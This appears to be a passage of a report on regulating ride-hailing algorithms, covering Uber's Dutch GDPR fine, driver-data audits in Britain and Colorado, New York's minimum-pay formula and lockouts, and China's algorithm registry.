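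The complaint covered several subjects, and the regulator dealt with them one at a time. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. On 17 August 2026, the regulator issued its decision on automated deactivation, with a fine of €824,990,000. The only larger GDPR fine was the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

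From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and the Dutch regulator found that it permanently closed some of these accounts if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL, the French regulator, says there was no human intervention. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had breached Article 22, and also Article 13 because it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

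The regulator avoided the argument over the Kraków reviewers by examining the block that came before their review. A driver whom the software has blocked earns nothing through Uber until somebody lifts the block, so the block is a decision with a significant effect, whatever an employee does later. This reasoning matters for Italy's new decree, which lets software suspend a rider's account for up to 72 hours for security reasons. The Italian rule may well be lawful, since Article 22 permits automated decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. But a platform that did the same in a country without such a law would be taking a considerable risk.

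Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. Sterling (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

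That number covers only one of the years in question and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out the temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which were probably far more common, so the fine of about €6.5 million per driver that it implies is probably too high. The regulator has not published a total for all affected drivers. It set the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, and the appeal will presumably address whether so large a share is justified if few drivers lost their accounts for good. Uber's logs should show which of the contradictory accounts of permanent deactivations is correct.

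The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Uber is also contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million.

Uber ended the practices in 2022, before the regulator issued its finding. The investigation had been under way since 2021, so the prospect of a penalty may have contributed, but Uber was also fighting the Amsterdam cases over deactivation at the time. A driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for an official finding that the decision was unlawful, and the complaint itself took six years. Drivers receive nothing from a fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

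The law could change before the appeals end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that a company could then rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision, and argues that this would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct.

The foundation WIE International has taken Uber to court in the Netherlands over pay. Its claim, summarised in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers anyone who has completed a trip for Uber since December 2020 in any of seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay or chooses who gets a ride. It wants the company to stop, delete the data it used to train the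 software and pay damages. The court has not yet ruled. The foundation's evidence of how the software affected drivers' earnings comes from research using trip records that drivers obtained through access requests.

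## Drivers who pooled their own trip records

An access request can give workers records that are more useful than an explanation of the algorithm. British drivers have the same right to a copy of their data as the claimants in Amsterdam, and Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that supported those claimants, has helped hundreds of them use it. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and three colleagues at Oxford pooled the files of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They describe it as the first large audit of an algorithm to rely on access requests. The files showed what Uber had paid, but not how it sets pay.

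### Forty files per driver

Each driver signed an affidavit that let Worker Info Exchange request the driver's data and receive the reply. Getting a reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them spreadsheets, from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers used Uber's guidance, weekly earnings reports and help from the drivers to work out what the columns meant. They then wrote a program that cleaned and joined the tables so that staff without technical training could read them.

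Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. When the researchers showed them a graph of hourly pay, the drivers called the line that included waiting time "the real line". They also wanted to know Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that the company keeps.

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the fare and the driver's pay vary independently from trip to trip. Both depend on the locations, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing fares in drivers' weekly reports and forbade drivers to ask passengers what they had paid. The files still contained the fares but had no trip numbers linking them to payments, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp.

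In February 2022 the "original fare" column in these records stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission charges disappeared. Uber was changing its payment system at the time to comply in part with a UK Supreme Court ruling. The correct fares did not reappear until February 2023, so the researchers could not calculate take rates for the year in between.

The researchers also had to work out when dynamic pricing began. Uber announced it in London in February 2023 but gave no dates for other regions. According to drivers and Worker Info Exchange, it covered the whole country by that summer. Most of the drivers in the study worked in London, so the researchers used February 2023 as the dividing line.

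### Hourly pay and Uber's share

The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first counted all the time drivers were logged in and ready to accept a trip, which an employment tribunal had ruled was working time. The second counted only the time they spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, as Uber does.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
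|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance. Dividing the first by the second gives the rough share of their time that drivers spent on paid work, about 60% before the change and 53% after. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips, which cost Uber almost nothing. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

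These averages include people who joined Uber after the change and earned more than existing drivers. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar working hours and experience, though those whose hourly earnings rose had accepted slightly more offers.

Before the study came out, the press reported that Uber was taking cuts as high as 47%. A spokesman replied that this was not the case over a whole week and that the take rate had been stable for many years. The researchers also found that the mean take rate was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%, and only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

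Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips, so a stable average rate per trip is misleading. If a driver completes one trip for £10 and another for £40, Uber keeps £12.50 at a fixed 25%. If it instead keeps 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, the average rate per trip is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17.

The researchers estimated that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, before other costs such as staff and computing, rose 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, as seems likely, rising prices probably account for a good part of the increase.

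Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers their average take rate for the week. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share, so its figure will usually be lower than the researchers'. It doesn't show the rate for each trip, so drivers can't use the average to check whether Uber takes more from expensive fares.

### Could drivers still predict their pay?

To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, then used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

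A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' knowledge of which trips pay well much less useful, at least for a time. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay was at least consistent after the change.

Some of the paper's other results don't fit this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, and one trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. The 2022 change in Uber's files could explain part of the collapse, if the models used the passenger's fare as an input. The evidence on predictability is therefore weaker than the evidence on waiting time and take rates.

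The whole study also has a sampling problem. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 had all chosen to sign up with a campaigning organisation, perhaps because they already had complaints about the company. Their mix of ages and sexes was fairly close to that of London's private hire drivers, though they were somewhat younger. The researchers accept that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time, such as passenger demand and the number of drivers. Drivers in the workshop thought a recent influx of new drivers had made waits longer, which could have happened without dynamic pricing.

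### FairFare and the take rate in Colorado

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name that the researchers built with a trade union in Colorado. The union had backed a ride-hailing transparency bill in 2023, but the bill failed. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

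The researchers first suggested that drivers display a code in their cars, which passengers would scan to report what they had paid. Drivers objected that Uber might deactivate them if a passenger complained. FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves pay records from gig workers' accounts. Once a driver agrees to take part and connects an Uber account, Argyle collects the driver's full trip history and updates it daily. Two researchers checked the records by taking rides together, one as the driver and the other as the passenger. FairFare covers only Uber because Lyft's records on Argyle did not include the passenger's price.

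The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 rides dating back to 2017. FairFare calculates the take rate for each ride as follows:

$$\text{take rate} = \frac{\text{platform fees}}{\text{rider price} - \text{tips}} \times 100$$

On an average trip in the Colorado data, the passenger paid $24.71, the driver got $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip, and Uber's fee was $7.44. The remaining 85 cents probably went on items such as tolls and taxes. The percentage Uber takes depends on what counts as the price and what counts as Uber's share.

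| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FairFare's formula, if the $24.71 includes the tip | 7.44 ÷ 21.89 | 34% |
| The same fee, without subtracting the tip | 7.44 ÷ 24.71 | 30% |
| Everything before the tip that the driver does not receive | 8.29 ÷ 21.89 | 38% |

The researchers report an overall take rate of 30%, but they excluded rides with a negative take rate, on which Uber lost money, and this raises the average. The British study kept such rides. A union and a company could easily quote different take rates for the same trip without either lying.

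The drivers surveyed guessed on average that Uber kept 55% of the fare, but it actually kept 33%, still well above the 21% they considered fair. Uber's share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. It was higher on surge rides, most commonly about 39% compared with 27% on other rides, so drivers did not get the full benefit of high demand.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers interviewed two of the union's organisers, who said the reports meant they no longer had to collect thousands of screenshots and had helped them decide what to ask for in the bill. The organisers found rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more especially useful in negotiations. Calacci and colleagues think averages were less attractive for public campaigning because they hid such rides.

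FairFare's contribution to the law that followed is unclear. The organisers believed it had influenced the wording, but the researchers could not trace any phrase in the bill to their data. The organisers had reason to speak well of the project, since they hoped to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organiser for the union. The final law did not set a maximum take rate or minimum pay.

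### What Colorado's law makes companies show

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 24-075* in June 2024, and its main duties took effect on 1 February 2025. The law made Colorado the first US state to require ride-hailing companies to disclose how they split fares, according to *Building on Colorado’s Success*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where some of FairFare's researchers worked.

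| Recipient | When | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | With each offer | Distance and direction to the destination, pay, expected miles and minutes, and any tip already offered |
| Driver | After each ride | What the passenger paid, what the driver received and the tip |
| Driver | At least monthly | Pay, tips, and the time and miles spent waiting, driving to passengers and carrying them |
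| Passenger | Before the app asks for a tip | What the passenger pays and what the driver receives |
| State labour division | Every six months from August 2026 | Deactivations and the results of appeals, details of a sample of up to one ride in a thousand, and every driver's pay, miles and working time |

These disclosures let a driver and passenger see that the driver received $13.60 of a $21.89 fare, but they don't explain how Uber's software calculated the split. The law requires companies to show the figures to drivers and passengers after the ride on a single screen, in larger type than anything else there. Drivers also receive a copy that they can consult for at least a year. Passengers have no such right, although Dalal, one of FairFare's researchers, had asked the state to make companies include the split in passengers' ride histories and receipts.

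Companies must report to the state how long each driver spent driving to passengers and carrying them, but not how long the driver spent waiting. The state would therefore miss much of a fall in hourly pay like the one the British study found, though drivers could calculate it from their own monthly summaries. Companies also don't have to report how many offers each driver received, so the state couldn't tell from these reports whether they illegally punish drivers for refusing rides by sending them fewer offers.

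A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each affected driver or passenger, plus a fine of $100 per violation. Drivers and passengers can sue for the damages themselves. If a company withheld the figures from 1,000 drivers, it could owe them $1 million, far more than a Spanish company risks for not informing its works council.

Drivers also gain some protection against deactivation. The company must normally explain the decision within 24 hours and answer an appeal within 14 days. A driver support organisation, which the companies fund at up to seven cents a ride, can represent the driver. But the appeal may be narrow. In its guidance on the law, *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics gives the example of a driver who loses an account because unfair reviews pushed their rating below the company's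 limit. The company may confirm the deactivation without considering whether the reviews were fair.

### Uber's lawsuit and its changes to the app

Uber sued three weeks before the disclosures were due to start. It argued that Colorado was violating its right to free speech by forcing it to tell customers, in its lawyer's words, "You take too much money." The state replied that Uber could add any context it liked. On 31 January 2025 Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the law. The Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025) reports that he criticised Uber for waiting so long and for suing officials who did not have the sole power to enforce the law. But he thought the detailed rules on what the screen must show might burden Uber's speech.

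Uber complied but changed its app in ways that drivers disliked. It stopped letting passengers tip during a ride and told drivers that the law was the reason. Uber told the Denver weekly Westword that it could not offer tipping earlier because the total fare is not final until the trip ends. But the law lets companies show the amount that a driver *will* receive, and the state now says explicitly in its guidance that passengers may tip before or during a ride.

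Uber also stopped letting drivers with high acceptance rates choose the areas where they worked. It had a better legal reason for this change, because the law forbids companies to restrict this option for drivers who refuse rides, but Uber could have offered it to everyone. The state's guidance suggests that companies could also keep such rewards by basing them on the number of rides a driver completes. Uber did not tell Westword which parts of the law had required the change. *Bumps in the Road* (Cheshire, 2025), an article in Westword, reported that Lyft and a driver-owned app, Co-op Colorado, were complying with the rules by February 2025.

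Uber claimed that the law reduced tips. Rostain, a law student at Harvard, writes that the company cited no data to support this and that some drivers reported higher tips. If tips did fall, it could be because Uber removed the option to tip during rides.

She also describes what the passenger's screen leaves out. In her example, a passenger pays $70 for a 41-minute trip and learns that the driver gets $25. The passenger might not know that the driver also spent nine minutes getting there, which makes the driver's pay $30 an hour before fuel and wear on the car. Waiting time would lower it further.

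Uber dropped its lawsuit on 11 November 2025 after settling with the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The parties did not disclose the terms. Three days later the state published the updated guidance, which allows tipping during rides and allows a "single screen" to require some scrolling. Both points make it easier for Uber to comply, so the settlement may have included them.

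The companies' first six-monthly reports were due on 1 August 2026, so the state has had at most one set of figures to use in any checks. The law has clearly changed what drivers and passengers can see, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed what drivers earn.

### What pooled records need, and what they can't answer

The 258 sets of British files all came from one company and were similar enough for a single program to process, unlike the few, mismatched replies that Spanish workers received. Having so many trips made it possible to see that Uber took more from expensive fares, which would be hard to find in one driver's records. Somebody with statistical training still had to match the payments to the trips, and an organisation that drivers trusted had to obtain the files and use the results. Worker Info Exchange uses the results in its campaigns, and the Colorado union used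 FairFare's reports while negotiating the bill.

Even so, drivers can't tell from pooled records why Uber offered a particular driver a particular sum. In early 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. If two drivers receive different pay for similar trips, the reason could be targeting or a small difference in timing or demand. Only Uber knows which factors its software used. A driver who wants to contest a payment would still need the kind of explanation that the Amsterdam court ordered.

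The researchers also depend on Uber to keep providing the same information. When Uber changed its files in 2022, the British study lost a year of take rates, and FairFare would stop working if Uber cut off Argyle's access. Colorado's law reduces this risk by listing the figures that companies must give drivers, so Uber can't remove the passenger's price by redesigning its systems. The state's guidance allows companies to send the monthly summaries as spreadsheets but doesn't require it. If a company shows them only in its app, somebody will have to copy out the figures before a statistician can use them.

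## New York City: trip records reported to a pay regulator

In New York City, companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day, currently Uber and Lyft, must file a record of every ride with the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses the city's taxis, hired cars and drivers. They do not have to explain how their software matches drivers with passengers or sets fares. Colorado's labour division gets details of only a small sample of rides, and drivers in Britain and Colorado had to assemble trip records themselves.

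### What a trip record contains

Each row in the commission's records is one trip. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Data Dictionary* (2025), the main fields are:

- the company, and the times when the passenger requested the ride, got in and got out;
- the zones where the trip began and ended;
- the distance and duration of the trip;
- the fare before tolls, tips, taxes and fees;
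- the driver's pay, excluding tolls and tips;
- tolls, tips, taxes and surcharges, in separate columns;
- whether the passenger asked for a shared or wheelchair-accessible ride, and got one.

Each row contains both the fare and the driver's pay, so nobody has to match them up as the Oxford researchers did with Uber's British files. The commission, not the company, chooses the columns.

The commission publishes the records without any driver identifier, so outsiders can check the pay for a trip but can't group the trips one driver made in a day. It also collects data on when drivers are logged in and the position of each available car at least once a minute, so it can measure the time drivers spend between passengers.

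### Estimating what drivers earned

In 2018 the commission wanted to know whether app drivers needed a minimum rate of pay. The economists James Parrott of the New School and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, answered this question in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018). They used company records of every app driver's earnings for four separate weeks in 2016 and 2017, which the commission had obtained through its legal powers. The October 2017 files covered about 61,000 drivers.

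Most of the files gave the time each driver spent with passengers but not the time spent waiting for them, and many drivers worked for several companies at once. The economists therefore used the commission's trip records to calculate each company's utilization rate, the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger. Dividing a driver's passenger hours by this rate gave an estimate of total working hours. A driver with 29 passenger hours at a company with a rate of 58%, for example, would have worked about 50 hours. They estimated total mileage in the same way and subtracted expenses of 58 cents a mile. With *U* as the utilization rate, the calculation was:

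$$\text{net hourly pay} = \frac{\text{pay} - 0.58 \times (\text{passenger miles}/U)}{\text{passenger hours}/U}$$

Drivers' median earnings were $14.25 an hour. About 85% of drivers earned less than $17.22, the hourly amount a self-employed driver would need to match the city's $15 minimum wage plus some paid time off.

Because the utilization rate is a company average, the method overstates the pay of drivers who waited longer than most. The estimate of expenses matters more. Parrott and Reich put expenses at $8.54 an hour, while an earlier paper co-written by Uber's chief economist used national averages to reach $5.33. Using the lower figure would raise estimated median pay to about $17.46, just above the proposed minimum. Parrott and Reich had good reasons for their higher estimate, since New York drivers must buy commercial insurance and they drive about 35,000 miles a year, mostly in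 city traffic. But trip records don't include expenses, so they relied partly on a survey that only 5.5% of drivers answered.

### The formula, worked on one trip

The commission adopted a pay standard on 4 December 2018, and it took effect on 1 February 2019, according to Parrott, Reich and colleagues, in *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*. Lyft challenged it in court and lost. The rule sets a minimum for each trip:

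$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{\text{miles} \times \text{rate per mile}}{U_{\text{distance}}} + \frac{\text{minutes} \times \text{rate per minute}}{U_{\text{time}}}$$

The mileage rate covers expenses and the minute rate pays for the driver's time. The formula divides both by the utilization rate to cover the time and miles drivers spend without a passenger. If drivers as a group have passengers half the time, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay $40. The commission at first used a utilization rate of 58% for both distance and time.

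The table applies the formula to the commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. The 2019 rates come from *Driver Pay Rates*, an unofficial copy of an old commission page, and the current ones from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). Both sources list rates after the division, so the basic rates in the table are calculated backwards from those.

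| | From February 2019 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate per mile | $0.631 | $0.879 |
| Divided by the distance rate | ÷ 0.58 = $1.088 | ÷ 0.685 = $1.283 |
| Pay for 7.5 miles | $8.16 | $9.62 |
| Basic rate per minute | $0.287 | $0.363 |
| Divided by the time rate | ÷ 0.58 = $0.495 | ÷ 0.533 = $0.681 |
| Pay for 30 minutes | $14.85 | $20.43 |
| Minimum for the trip | $23.01 | $30.05 |

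A driver can repeat this calculation with only the distance and duration of the trip, or use the calculator on the commission's website. A commission unit investigates complaints about pay. Uber must pay at least the minimum, regardless of how its software arrived at the offer.

### Pay, fares and access to work after 2019

*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) examines nearly 500 million trips from August 2017 to December 2019. Before the minimum pay rule took effect, companies paid less than that minimum on about half of trips. They met it on 96% of trips in the rule's first month and on 99% in the rest of 2019.

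Between June 2018 and June 2019, drivers' average pay per trip rose 8.9%, from $14.87 to $16.20, and their average hourly pay before expenses rose 8.8%, from $28.27 to $30.75. Fares rose 5.9%, but passengers waited about a minute less. The number of trips from April to December rose 5.9% from a year earlier, compared with 3.6% in Chicago, which had no pay standard.

The city had already capped the number of app vehicles in August 2018, and a state charge of $2.75 on app trips in much of Manhattan began the day after the pay rule, so Koustas and colleagues call their results a "bundled effect". Two of them had helped design the rule, and the commission had no driver pay data for the six months before it started. The near-universal compliance is much more certain than the effect on fares or demand.

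In April 2019 Uber and Lyft stopped taking on new drivers in the city, and later they began to limit how many could log in at quiet times. Parrott and Reich had expected the companies to admit fewer new drivers, and saw that as a way to keep existing drivers busier. But the login limits shut out people who had already bought cars for the work.

### The 2024 lockouts

The trip records and the legal formula let the commission tell whether a company had underpaid a driver on any given trip, which neither Spain's works councils nor the drivers in the Amsterdam cases could do. But the companies could influence one of the numbers in the formula.

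By 2024 the commission was recalculating the industry's utilization rate every year. If it was at least 53%, the companies could use 58% in the formula for the next year. If it was lower, they had to use the actual figure. Do (2025) explained in *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* that this margin was meant to stop companies from locking drivers out over small fluctuations. But a drop in the rate from 53% to 52.9% would change the divisor in the formula from 0.58 to 0.529, which would raise the minimum for every trip by almost 10% for a year.

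In 2024 the rate began to fall below 53%, and the companies responded by blocking drivers from their apps. Suppose 1,000 drivers are logged in during a slow hour and spend a combined 450 hours with passengers, a rate of 45%. If the company locks out 200 idle drivers, the same 450 hours are divided among 800 drivers and the rate rises to 56%. Passengers get no more rides than before, but any time the 200 spend waiting to get back in no longer counts.

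Journalists exposed the lockouts with drivers' help. After Bloomberg first reported them, the companies said they were rare. Bloomberg then built a reporting tool on WhatsApp, collected reports from more than 800 drivers and interviewed 118 of them, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. It found lockouts at practically every hour of the week, hundreds of them near areas where Uber was charging surge prices. Because the drivers chose to report, their reports are weak evidence about the average driver, but they do refute the claim that lockouts were rare. Uber's spokesman Josh Gold agreed that the lockouts were "horrible", according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, though both companies said they were necessary.

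Trip records alone would have been a poor way to find the lockouts, because a driver who can't log in makes no trip. The commission could see that drivers were spending fewer hours on the apps, but drivers also log off for lunch or because business is slow.

Bloomberg put the withheld pay in the millions of dollars, while the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, warned that drivers could lose more than $1 billion a year. That would be about $4 on each of the 239 million trips that the two companies dispatched in 2024. A loss of that size on the sample trip, which then paid about $27.70, implies a true utilization rate of about 50%. The commission later calculated a rate of 53.3% for the last 12 months without lockouts, so the comptroller's figure looks high unless demand fell sharply afterwards.

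Then-Mayor Eric Adams negotiated a short-term deal with the companies, and Uber said its lockouts ended that September. According to amNewYork, the drivers' union asked the commission to ignore what it called "manipulated data" when setting the next year's pay. The minute rate from March 2025 matches a utilization rate of 58%, not one below 53%, so the companies seem to have got what they wanted from the lockouts.

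### Rewriting the formula

In June 2025 the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission changed the formula and regulated lockouts directly. Its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) fixes the utilization rate at 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, based on data from May 2023 to April 2024, before the lockouts. The commission will no longer update the rates automatically and can change them only through a public rulemaking.

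The companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before barring them from the app for a day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must normally leave access open for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine. The companies must report when a driver became unavailable or the app blocked a login, and give a reason from a list that includes "supply management". The reports now include information that was missing in 2024, when drivers' messages to Bloomberg supplied it.

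The access rules still allow some lockouts. A company can keep drivers off the app if it warns them three days ahead, and it can remove them without notice for breaking its policies, including by refusing too many rides. A company that wanted fewer drivers on a slow afternoon could apply its refusal policy more strictly.

A fixed utilization rate removes the reward for lockouts, but it also removes the automatic penalty for taking on too many drivers. If a company adds thousands of drivers and the true rate falls to 48%, it can keep paying as though the rate were 53.3% until the commission acts.

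The new formula reduced some drivers' pay. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that on 1 August 2025 the mileage rate fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the minute rate rose from $0.605 to $0.659. The mileage rate fell because the commission now divided its estimate of drivers' per-mile expenses by 68.5% instead of 58%, even though that estimate had gone up. In a comment on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), one driver complained that many were now earning less.

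He was right about faster trips, because the minimum fell for any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour. The minimum for the sample trip, at 15 miles an hour, rose by 32 cents, but the minimum for a 15-mile trip that also took half an hour fell by almost a dollar. The commission measured its headline increase of 5% against the 2024 rates, and the increase included an inflation adjustment that drivers had already received in March.

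### The companies' case

Uber objected that the commission's old formula averaged utilization across the industry. "The city's rule bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures," its spokesperson Freddi Goldstein said, as TribLive reported. Uber's drivers had been busier than Lyft's that year. Parrott and Reich had proposed a separate rate for each company, which would have met this objection but required Lyft to pay its drivers more per trip than Uber. Lyft told City Limits that the formula worked against drivers because it forced companies to limit when drivers could earn.

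The commission replied that the companies had caused the problem by taking on new drivers for years without enough trips for them. Uber also said that during the lockouts drivers had on average earned more, spent more time online and done more trips than a year earlier, according to News 12's *Bronx rideshare drivers continue to deal with lockouts*. Those averages could be correct even if the drivers whom the app locked out lost a lot of income.

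Uber's other objections, in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments* (2025), were about the commission's own transparency. Uber said the commission had based its new expense estimate on a survey but released none of the survey materials until hours before the first comment deadline, when it sent Uber 32 documents totaling more than 600 pages. Uber also said that the commission had chosen the 12 months for the new utilization rates after the fact, and that nothing would constrain how it revised them in future.

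These are reasonable complaints. Only 4.8% of drivers gave usable answers to the survey, and those who worked more than 40 hours a week were overrepresented. The commission extended the comment period by a month and accepted that old cars keep some resale value, which reduced the basic mileage rate from 87.1 to 85 cents and took about 23 cents off the sample trip. It defended the rest by pointing to a study that Uber had funded. The two studies nearly agreed on fuel and insurance, but the commission put the cost of buying a car at 28 cents a mile, about twice the Uber-funded study's 13.8 cents.

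The companies also predicted that higher pay would mean higher fares, fewer passengers and less work for drivers. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) reports that Uber and Lyft trips were 4.9% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. Drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses have mostly stayed between about $1,100 and $1,400 since 2021, with a modest rise after the new rates took effect. The review describes lockouts in the past tense but doesn't state how many the companies have reported under the new rules or whether the commission has fined anyone.

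In November 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to the commission's board, subject to the city council's approval. In the NYC Mayor's Office's announcement, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (2026), Deputy Mayor Julie Su said that app companies "keep per-trip pay out of view". The commission has the driver's pay for every trip, so she probably meant what drivers see in the app. The new members would have a say in the formula, since its utilization rates now change only by a vote of the board.

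## China: registering algorithms with the state and explaining them to riders

Since March 2022, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has collected descriptions of algorithms, whereas New York's regulator collects a record of every ride but no description of the software. The Chinese rules, translated into English in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), cover social media feeds, search results and the software that dispatches workers.

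### What companies file and what the public can read

Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to register. That test suits a social network better than a delivery app, but *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes some filings that deal with harm to migrants working in food delivery.

A company must file within 10 working days of launching a service and report any change within 10 working days. The filing includes the company's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the text the company intends to publish. The regulator has 30 working days to issue a registration number, or to refuse if documents are missing. A company can therefore get a number by sending a complete file, without anyone examining how the algorithm treats people.

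The first 30 public entries appeared in August 2022. Most entries consisted of a single page with six short answers. For its list of trending searches, the social network Weibo gave what amounts to this formula:

$$\text{popularity} = (\text{searches} + \text{discussion} + \text{sharing}) \times \text{interaction rate}$$

Readers learn which parameters count and how they combine, but not how Weibo measures them. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed the disclosed information.

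The regulator gets more. Screenshots in the register's user manual show that companies must name the data sets behind the model and their sources, state whether the algorithm uses personal data, and upload a security assessment. Companies don't appear to hand over code. It is unclear how much officials can do with this material. At one meeting, staff of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly had to explain their algorithms to officials using metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du thought the register would at least show officials what to ask for next. Companies must keep records and supply data and technical help when the authorities inspect them, so officials can demand answers. But inspectors must keep business secrets confidential, and riders are unlikely to hear much of what they find.

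Companies must also publish the "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms" of their algorithms, and give an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on users' interests. It is unclear whether riders count as users.

Article 20 requires companies to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. It does not require them to explain how those algorithms work. Companies that fail to register or to inform users can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) if they refuse to correct the problem or the case is serious, but Article 20 has no penalty of its own. Officials must enforce it through other laws, and the labour ministry concedes that existing labour law is hard to apply to platform work.

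### Meituan's delivery times

By then, delivery times had been a public issue for 18 months. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, based on six months of research, into Meituan and its rival Ele.me. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* recounts its findings that the companies' algorithms had progressively shortened delivery times, and that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up. In Shanghai, in the first half of 2017, one rider was injured or killed every two and a half days. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, which critics said shifted responsibility to customers.

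Meituan, which had 4.72 million active riders in 2020, published two explanations of its algorithms in 2021, and the company is the only source for what they say. In September it said that its system made four estimates of the delivery time, one from a model and three as safeguards, and used the longest. In November it said that the system looked for riders who had time to spare and were already heading the right way.

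Suppose the four estimates for an order are 31, 33, 34 and 36 minutes. The rider gets 36 and knows it is the longest, but can't tell how Meituan calculates any of them or whether all four are shorter than they would have been a year earlier. The magazine's main complaint was that delivery times kept shrinking, and Meituan could have responded by publishing the average time allowed for the same distances over several years. The Next Web reports that times kept shrinking after 2021, when eight ministries also issued guidelines on platform workers' rights, but it gives no figures.

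### The end of fines for late deliveries

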